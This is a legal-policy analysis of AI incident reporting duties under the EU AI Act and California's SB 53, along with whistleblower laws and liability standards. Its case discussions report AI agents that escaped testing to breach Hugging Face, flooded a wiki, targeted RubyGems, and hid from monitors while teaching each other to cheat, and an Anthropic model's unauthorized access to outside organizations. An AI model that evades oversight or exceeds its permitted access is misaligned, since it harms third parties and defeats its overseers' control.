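The EU's reporting duty is in Article 55 of its AI Act and applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains how to comply. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

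The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left Article 55 in force. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later. Those systems have a separate incident reporting rule, Article 73. Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

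### What a developer must put in writing

Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, a provider must test its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets out how providers document their compliance with these duties. By the time a model goes on the market, its provider sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office receives the full text, except for anything that national security law requires the provider to remove, while the public receives at most a summary.

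Under SB 53, a short summary would be enough, but a Model Report must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, justify in detail why the company considers the risk acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test.

This document would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer because it resembles the risk analyses that led to larger punitive awards in Viscusi's experiment. The Code lets developers make it less damaging, since an estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or just a word such as "moderate". A company worried about American juries will probably choose the word, which gives the AI Office less information.

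The Code protects outside testers more than it protects the companies. Signatories promise not to take legal action against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, if the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's procedure for disclosing weaknesses. That procedure normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This promise is close to the safe harbor Klyman and colleagues asked Congress for, but it binds only companies that signed the Code.

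### From the incident to the report

Suppose the hospital in the running example is in Lyon, and patients die after someone uses the company's model to shut down the hospital's network. SB 53 and SB 3444 probably would not cover this, because a person directed the attack. The AI Act is broader because it defines a serious incident as one that leads "directly or indirectly" to any of four outcomes, including death.

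Article 55 says only that the provider must report "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines in days.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within | Listed in the Act's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days | No |
| A death | 10 days | Yes |
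| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

The company would have five days to report because this was a cyberattack, or two days if the damage to the hospital's operations was irreversible. The deadline runs from when the company learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved, so a company could delay it by not investigating. To prevent this, the Code has signatories watch police and media reports, social media and incident databases for signs that their models were involved.

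The first report gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the model, the chain of events and the company's response. If the company doesn't yet know something, it says so. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

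Staged reports suit a company that is still working out what happened, as OpenAI was for several days after the Hugging Face breach. But the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, according to *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A company can therefore still dispute whether a breach was "serious".

### Confidentiality and fines

The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The last paragraph of Article 55 requires officials to treat what they receive according to Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule. They must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, among other interests, but can still exchange information with other authorities and issue warnings. A journalist can ask the Commission for a copy under the EU's law on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to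 protect commercial interests or an investigation.

A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers when the Commission requests information. If the company in the hospital example has a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

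The threat of a fine can outweigh the fear of lawsuits in a near miss, where the company finds the weakness in hospital networks before anyone exploits it. In the earlier figures, a memo naming the weakness raised the company's chance of losing a lawsuit by thirty points. Assuming a 1% chance of a harm that leads to a lawsuit, the memo's expected cost was $30 million. A 5% chance of the maximum fine has the same expected cost, so a company that cared only about money would report if it thought the chance of that fine was above 5%.

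After the attack, a lawsuit is almost certain, so p is close to 100% and the same thirty points cost 1 × $10 billion × 0.30, or $3 billion, five times the maximum fine. The company can't hide the attack, but its lawyers can try to keep the root cause analysis as bland as possible, and the threat of a fine may not stop them. The fine is therefore most likely to outweigh the fear of liability when the incident is a near miss, but Article 55 does not require companies to report near misses.

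### Can a report help the victims' lawyers?

Article 78's confidentiality duty binds the officials who receive a report, but the company has its own copy. Families suing in the United States can ask for that copy in discovery, just as they can with reports to California. Families in Lyon would find this harder, because most EU countries don't have American-style discovery and a claimant usually has to identify the document. But they can learn from the Code which documents a signatory should have, what those documents should contain and how long the company should keep them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also lets courts order defendants to disclose evidence.

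The hospital has a reporting duty too. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires hospitals and other important organizations to notify national authorities of significant incidents, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. Under Article 23, the "mere act of notification" does not subject the organization to increased liability (European Union, 2022). This protects the hospital when it reports the attack, but not the AI company whose model made the attack possible.

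The AI Act has no equivalent sentence. The closest is in a recital of the Code, where signatories recognize that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A recital is an introductory statement that creates no duties of its own. The Commission repeated the point in the reporting template it published on November 4, 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, compares this with the EU's approach to personal data breaches and says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

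The European Commission's guidelines don't fill the gap. Its draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers Article 73 and expressly excludes reports under Article 55. Its guidelines on general-purpose models mainly explain who counts as a provider and when a model is on the market.

The recital probably would not help much in court. The families never signed the Code, and neither the Code nor the template binds a judge. The wording also does not address the problem in an American case, where a company's statement can be evidence against it even if it conceded no wrongdoing.

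Even a copy of the NIS2 sentence would give companies only limited protection. Suppose the company discloses in its final report on the Lyon attack that the model's filter for hacking requests had been off for three weeks, and that an engineer had complained about it. The sentence would stop the families from arguing that the company is more liable because it reported the attack to the AI Office. It would not clearly stop them from reading the report to the court, and they could still prove the same facts with the server logs and the engineer's testimony. The sentence would therefore remove only the liability risk created by the act of reporting, which may be much smaller than the risk created by the report's contents.

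The sentence might still be worth having, because a lawyer with two days to decide whether an event is a "serious incident" may worry that filing a report concedes that it is one. The sentence would ease that worry with almost no harm to victims. Keeping the report's contents out of court would require a restriction on how the report can be used. Germany has such a restriction for breaches of personal data. Its regulators generally cannot use a company's compulsory notification to fine that company unless it consents, though the rule does not cover private lawsuits. The AI Act lacks even this limited protection, so the AI Office can use a company's report in an investigation of the company.

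### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on July 20, so the Code would have required a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach by July 25.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law required an incident report. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released.

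There are two answers to Küsters. First, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, points out that another of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Second, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which doesn't seem to describe an accidental escape. In September, MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed updating to cover models still in testing.

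The answer based on GPT-5.6 Sol seems the stronger of the two, but it depends on which models OpenAI happened to be testing that week. If every agent had run on unreleased models, OpenAI would have had a good argument that it had no duty to report to the AI Office. The Code refers to incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

OpenAI reported anyway, under a regime that keeps reports confidential and was about to gain the power to impose fines. This is only mild evidence that such a regime works, because OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret.

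### The wiki report that may not exist

On September 7, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but would not say when it had arrived. Nolan and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relays Reuters, both took the report to be about the wiki. New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

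Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki incident. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Regnier mentions a report without clearly saying which incident it covered. Regnier may have been referring to the earlier Hugging Face report when answering questions about the wiki. The Commission has apparently not published the report, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI ever filed a formal one on the wiki incident.

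OpenAI probably didn't have to report the episode. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) compares it with each outcome in the Act's definition. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and no published account points to a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights. That leaves serious harm to property, but some 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned website are hard to count as that. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits poorly too, because anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents didn't need to break in to post.

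Alarmingly, agents under test were secretly teaching each other to cheat and to hide from the people monitoring them. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so it has no category for a model that behaves dangerously without harming anyone. California's law at least has a category for deceptive models.

The wiki incident looks more like what the Code calls a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss doesn't trigger an incident report. But if a near miss involving the company's model or a similar one seriously undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, the company has to update its Model Report and show the AI Office the new version. The AI Office could have learned of the wiki incident that way, with no deadline except "a reasonable amount of time", but the public would probably never have known.

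If OpenAI did file a report on the wiki, it went further than the law required. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis 2026) suggests that the recital on wrongdoing made this easier, because filing no longer looked like admitting wrongdoing. That is possible, but OpenAI had also just publicly promised to disclose more, and reading the rules narrowly that week would have looked bad.

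A third case suggests a narrower approach. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's opening sentence describes the lack of a report as a failure to comply with the law, though the article adds that the law isn't clear about how serious an incident must be. OpenAI probably had nothing to report if its account is right. If the researchers are right, whether it had to report the incident depends on whether an attempted intrusion counts as a serious breach.

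### The AI Office starts asking questions

In October the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. They concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. The AI Office sent them after finding the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. There is no public sign that it had fined either company by early December.

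The AI Office can avoid some of the weaknesses in the reporting duty by requesting information from a company. It can ask about an event without first proving that it was a "serious incident", and the company can be fined for a misleading answer. The company can still contest the request if the testing exemption puts the event outside the Act.

The requests could also make companies warier of volunteering information, since these two had disclosed something and then faced formal questions about it. Article 30 of NIS2 (European Union, 2022) addresses this worry by letting organizations report near misses voluntarily without incurring any obligation they would not otherwise have had, though prosecutors can still pursue crimes. A similar rule in the AI Act would have given OpenAI a natural way to report the wiki. The AI Office could still ask further questions, as it can whether or not a company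 comes forward.

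## Whistleblower protections in California, Washington and the EU

Incident reporting laws rely on companies to describe their own failures, even when they fear that plaintiffs and regulators will use the reports against them. Whistleblower laws give the authorities another source of information by forbidding employers to punish people who report certain kinds of information to specified recipients. An engineer can then tell the attorney general about a dangerous weakness while the company's lawyers are still advising it to stay silent.

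The engineer worries about losing their job or shares, or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A whistleblower law reduces those worries but not the company's fear of liability, because the hospital patients' families can still sue using whatever the engineer reveals.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. William Saunders, who resigned from one of its safety teams that February, told a Senate hearing that those who refused would "lose all the equity" they had in the company. The agreement also barred employees who signed it from telling anyone they had done so, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

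Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of shares at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The law gave him little protection, but press coverage of the agreements in May 2024 led OpenAI to say it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and to release most former employees from the promise.

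The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

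California has since met some of these requests, and Congress is considering a broader bill. Only the EU protects employees who go public, and only under certain conditions.

| | SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU directive, applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, board members, and colleagues or relatives at risk of retaliation |
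| What they must reasonably believe | The company poses a catastrophic danger or has violated SB 53 | The company broke federal law, left its AI open to theft or failed to respond to a serious danger | The information is true and concerns a breach of the AI Act |
| Protected recipients | The attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can act on it | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager or colleague who can act on it | The employer's own channel, national authorities, the AI Office |
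| Press or public | Not protected | Not protected | Protected under certain conditions |
| Remedies for retaliation | Court orders, legal fees and remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law |

### What an employee can report under SB 53

Any employee of a frontier developer can report a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to apply a promised safeguard. When the reported danger involves no violation of law, the act protects only "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

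The danger test would not protect a covered engineer who told the attorney general that the model can guide a criminal through a hospital's network, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks that a person directs. The test could apply if the engineer warned that an agent might attack hospitals by itself. Even when a person directs the attack, the engineer might have protection if the company had promised to test for such attacks and hadn't done so. Employees therefore have more to report when a company's safety framework is precise.

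*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls the provisions a partial success. LawAI points out that employees can for the first time correct what a company has said about its safety framework, at least by telling the authorities. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the conditions make the law "all but unusable". Both object to the high threshold for harm and the exclusion of contractors, but they disagree about how much protection the remaining provisions offer.

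LawAI and Luskin disagree about who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and on a broad reading it could include everyone in information security. Luskin considers it narrow. Before reporting anything, employees have to guess which reading a court will adopt, so the uncertainty may deter them even if LawAI is right. They also may not know whether the law applies to their employer, because companies often keep secret how much computing power is behind their models. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information.

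Luskin also writes that whistleblowers would have to show that a risk was foreseeable and material, and that a good-faith belief would not be enough. The act requires only "reasonable cause to believe" rather than proof, a standard that LawAI considers favorable to whistleblowers. But the employee still needs grounds for expecting harm above the act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Such harm is hard to estimate for a new technology, and LawAI worries that this will discourage reports. New York law, by contrast, protects people who report a serious danger even if it threatens only one person.

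The San Francisco Public Press lists SB 53 as giving employees no protection before harm occurs. The newspaper seems to have confused two of the act's definitions. Most types of "critical safety incident" require an injury, but for whistleblowers that term mainly determines which employees are covered. Those employees can report a danger, which exists before anyone is hurt. The text supports the act's author, Scott Wiener, who told the newspaper that he thought it protected reports made "before or after" the harm.

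### How contractors lost their protection

An earlier draft protected "employees and contractors", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Early versions also covered board members and corporate officers. An expert panel convened by Governor Newsom had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, limited the protections to employees in safety roles. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press he could not recall the details.

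Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies were worried about bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets. Gandhi said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. The trade-secret worry seems weak, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and people inside the company, not to competitors or journalists. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also notes that whistleblower reports to the attorney general are exempt from public-records requests.

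The exclusion matters because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in tests and look for dangerous abilities. A contractor who finds the hospital weakness may know more about it than anyone on the permanent staff. LawAI adds that outside evaluation companies have no protection from retaliation either, even if they help a government investigation.

### The anonymous channel and the board

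SB 53 requires large developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. It must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. LawAI points out that someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore be unprotected if the company learned who they were. In a small safety team, a manager might recognize the author from the details of the report, and the act does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify them.

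The quarterly reports also affect the company's liability. In California, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages from a corporation for an employee's conduct generally has to tie that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent. If a warning about hospital networks reached the directors and they ignored it, the families would have a much stronger case. The channel gives directors a reason to act on warnings, or at least to record why they didn't. It also gives the company a reason to have its lawyers run the investigation, so that it can claim privilege. LawAI warns that this could deter employees from reporting, because in-house lawyers owe their duty to the company.

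A covered employee who sues over a firing must show that their report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. A judge can block retaliation while the case continues, and that order stays in force during an appeal. Luskin objects that the section doesn't specify back pay or damages, but LawAI expects that employees can recover damages. The section preserves remedies under other state laws, which makes LawAI's view more plausible.

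California can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for misleading the public. Luskin notes that SB 53 also permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration, so a company might be able to keep the evidence in a retaliation case out of public view.

### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. The engineer who found the hospital weakness would be protected if the company had failed to respond appropriately,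 whether the likely attacker was a criminal or a rogue agent.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require that a whistleblower "reasonably believes" the report, which is close to SB 53's standard. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, instead describes good faith as enough. The bill is broader than SB 53 mainly because it covers more kinds of danger and more people. It also names members of Congress as recipients of reports, while LawAI and Luskin both doubt that members count as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

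Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department reached no decision within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first. But an exit agreement like OpenAI's could forbid criticism in the press, because the bill doesn't protect public statements. The bill also covers only a "lawful act" of providing information, so an employee who copied confidential files might have to argue that copying them was legal.

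The Senate bill was referred to committee the day it was introduced and has not moved since, according to BillTrack50. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* records that a companion bill was introduced in the House the same day. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also report that a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. As of early December, there was no public sign that Congress had enacted any of them.

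Congress could also weaken existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The wording of such a law would determine whether SB 53's employee protections survive.

Federal securities law already lets employees tell the SEC that a company has misled investors. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. Once a company's shares are publicly traded, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An engineer could use these laws to report false statements about escaped models in a prospectus, but not to report that the models were dangerous if they thought the prospectus was accurate.

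### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, it has covered reports of breaches of that act since August 2, 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and respond to its substance within three months. Employees can report directly to the authorities instead.

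The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives who might suffer retaliation in their own jobs. LawAI criticizes SB 53 for omitting this protection, because spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI. Under the directive, if an employer punishes a whistleblower, a court presumes the punishment was retaliation and the employer has to justify it. Whistleblowers cannot sign away these rights.

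In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can submit reports in any official EU language and stay anonymous while answering the office's follow-up questions. For the tool's first eight months, though, someone who reported only a breach of the AI Act could not count on the EU Whistleblower Directive to protect them from retaliation if their employer identified them.

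The directive protects an employee who goes to the press if they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time. It also protects an employee who goes public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with it effectively. This comes closest to what the "Right to Warn" letter asked for, but unlike the federal bill, it requires a suspected breach of law. A company that ignores the hospital weakness may be breaking its duty to reduce systemic risks. An employee worried about an unreleased model has a harder decision, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing before release. The employee would still be protected if their belief was reasonable but mistaken.

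Many of the relevant employees work in California. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but a European court would struggle to undo a firing there, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators as protected recipients. A colleague in Dublin with a contract under Irish law cannot rely on SB 53. Two employees of the same company could therefore know about the same danger but be able to report it safely only to different governments.

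### Who has used the protections?

No one has yet published counts of how often employees use these laws. California's attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about reports from covered employees, starting on January 1, 2027. The AI Office doesn't appear to have released figures for its tool.

Most publicly known cases involve concerns that SB 53's danger test would not cover. A former xAI engineer sued in California, alleging that the company fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot Grok, including safety and discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee,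 which she denies, and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. SB 53 would require a company to prove such an explanation only if the employee's report qualified for protection.

SB 53 also does not protect employees who speak to the press, and those who spoke to Reuters about OpenAI's wiki incident relied on anonymity instead. If someone at OpenAI found the agents' messages in June, as the independent researchers suspect, a report to the attorney general then could have warned the state weeks before the Hugging Face breach. It is not publicly known whether anyone made such a report.

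Company policies cover some of what the laws leave out. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and its September 2026 framework lets any employee flag an incident and appeal a decision not to publish it. SB 53 covers a narrower group of employees. But OpenAI can change its policy, and the appeal goes to the same leadership that may want to keep the incident quiet.

### Disclose first, or write less down?

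None of these laws reduces a company's legal risk when its chief executive forecasts a 10% chance of catastrophe, because they protect workers from dismissal, not companies from lawsuits. Only the EU protects public warnings by ordinary employees. The laws give more protection to warnings inside the company and reports to the government. Jan Leike's email telling OpenAI's board that safety came third might be protected today if it concerned a catastrophic danger, but his public post after leaving would not be.

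The threat of exposure can still influence the company by making silence riskier. In the earlier figures, the families have a 30% chance of winning if the company discovers the hospital weakness and keeps quiet, and a 60% chance if it puts the weakness in writing and discloses it. Suppose that the 30% rises to 70% if an employee reveals the weakness, because the company will look as though it hid the danger, and that legal protection raises the probability of an employee speaking up from 10% to 40%.

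| | Expected loss if the company stays silent | Expected loss if it discloses | Cost of candor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees unprotected | $34 million | $60 million | $26 million |
| Employees protected | $46 million | $60 million | $14 million |

With whistleblower protection, the silent company's expected loss is 0.01 × $10 billion × (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70), or $46 million. The expected loss from disclosure is unchanged, but it is now only $14 million more than the loss from silence. With these numbers, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 75% before a company would disclose out of fear of lawsuits alone. Protection would make less difference if the families could get the same information by questioning engineers under oath.

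Regulators add to the pressure, because California's attorney general, who receives employees' reports, also sues AI companies. The California Attorney General's office (2026) announced its case against OpenAI in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, accusing the company of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. An employee with records of those tests would be a valuable witness. LawAI expects companies that report an incident to the state to tell their staff, so that employees don't report it again to the attorney general, which would make companies more open internally even if the public learned nothing.

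The company could also fix the weakness, as the law's supporters hope, or tell fewer employees about it. If telling fewer employees brought the chance of exposure back down to 10%, the company would save $12 million without making anyone safer.

Evidence from finance suggests that the threat of exposure changes how companies behave. In a 2022 study, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that the SEC's whistleblower reward program reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to it, relative to companies already subject to similar state laws. This supports the hope that companies will fix problems, but the study did not measure how openly they discussed risk.

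The rewards may have mattered as much as the protection. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward.

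Internal channels may help companies too. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined nearly two million internal reports from about a thousand public companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This may be partly because well-run companies encourage employees to speak up and also get into less trouble.

The best evidence that exposing companies' internal documents makes them write less comes from Facebook, now Meta. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the SEC, Congress and the press. Within weeks the company made some internal discussion groups on safety private to limit leaks. The former researchers who went to the Senate in 2025 alleged that the company also changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures. It allegedly suggested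 that researchers involve lawyers, so that privilege would protect their communications, and describe findings more vaguely, avoiding words such as "illegal". Meta calls the researchers' evidence selective.

This example involves a single company, which also faced a growing number of lawsuits, so the leak may not have been the only cause. Haugen also took documents to the press, which probably alarmed Meta more than a confidential call to a regulator would have. But the alleged advice closely resembles the steps that data-breach lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues they took to keep findings out of court. AI companies also restrict access to their models and research to prevent theft, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a new restriction was meant to stop spies or whistleblowers.

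A duty to keep records would make it harder for a company to respond this way. The EU's Code of Practice already requires its signatories to document their risk estimates and test results in detail. California's SB 53 requires only summaries, so a company can legally leave much of its reasoning unwritten. If California required complete test records, an employee who noticed a missing record could report it as a violation without having to predict how many people the model might kill.

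## Strict liability and other standards of fault

The families in the hospital example want the safety team's emails because they have to prove that the company was careless. SB 3444 would have required victims of some of the largest disasters to prove recklessness, which would have made such emails matter more. A legislature could instead change the standard of fault so that a company's knowledge matters less. Strict liability would reduce the importance of knowledge the most, but some other proposals would increase it.

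### A duty to deal with known risks

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. The Reuters article *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) cited an aide who said companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps and send auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

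*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that nobody had published the bill's text by then, and there is no clear sign that a text has appeared since. President Trump said that existing law was adequate, which suggested he would not sign the bill. The first headline described the duty as covering "known" risks, while the aides described it more broadly. The choice between these versions would greatly affect how candid companies are about risks.

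Suppose Congress required developers to mitigate only the catastrophic risks they actually knew about, and let victims sue over a breach. A company that had never looked into attacks on hospitals would have a good defense, and the families' chance of winning might fall from 30% to 10%. Their chance against a company that had written about the danger might stay at 40%. Assume, as before, a 1% chance of a harm that leads to a lawsuit and $10 billion in damages. The silent company then expects to lose $10 million and the candid one $40 million, so candor costs $30 million, three times as much as under ordinary negligence.

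Such a duty also discourages testing, much as Wagner argued about toxic chemicals. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has the hospital weakness. A $2 million test would find it, and a complete fix would cost $50 million, so testing the model and fixing any weakness found would cost $12 million on average. If the company does nothing, a weak model has a 5% chance of leading to an attack, which makes the overall chance 1%, as in the base example. Under ordinary negligence, the company expects to lose $30 million by doing nothing, so the test is worth running. Under the known-risk duty, it expects to lose $10 million, so it saves $2 million on average by not testing.

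As a partial answer to this problem, courts often treat someone who strongly suspects a fact but deliberately avoids confirming it as if they knew it. This rule would apply to a manager who cancels a test for fear of the result, if the plaintiff can prove that motive, but not to a company that never thought of the test.

Ignorance is less of an excuse under a duty to prevent *foreseeable* harm, because the duty covers what a reasonable developer would have discovered. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act takes this approach, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Congress could also require testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing before release and create a voluntary system for reporting incidents. In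 the Senate talks, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted experts at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models.

If the law required the hospital test, skipping it would itself be a breach. The families' chance of winning against the silent company might then rise to 35%, and candor would cost $5 million. But a list of required tests helps only with dangers that someone thought to include, and a general duty to test for "catastrophic risks" lets the company choose where to look. Government auditors would help more, because the company could not choose to stay ignorant of what they found.

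Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower duty for AI agents. Their bill would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil. Which limits are reasonable depends partly on how well the model can hack, so a company's own test results would remain central evidence.

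### What happens when fault no longer matters

Under strict liability, the families have to prove only that the company's model caused their loss. Whether the chief executive foresaw the attack doesn't affect compensation, so the company's chance of losing is the same with the candid statement (q1) as without it (q0). For example, if the families have an 80% chance of proving causation, q1 and q0 are both 80%.

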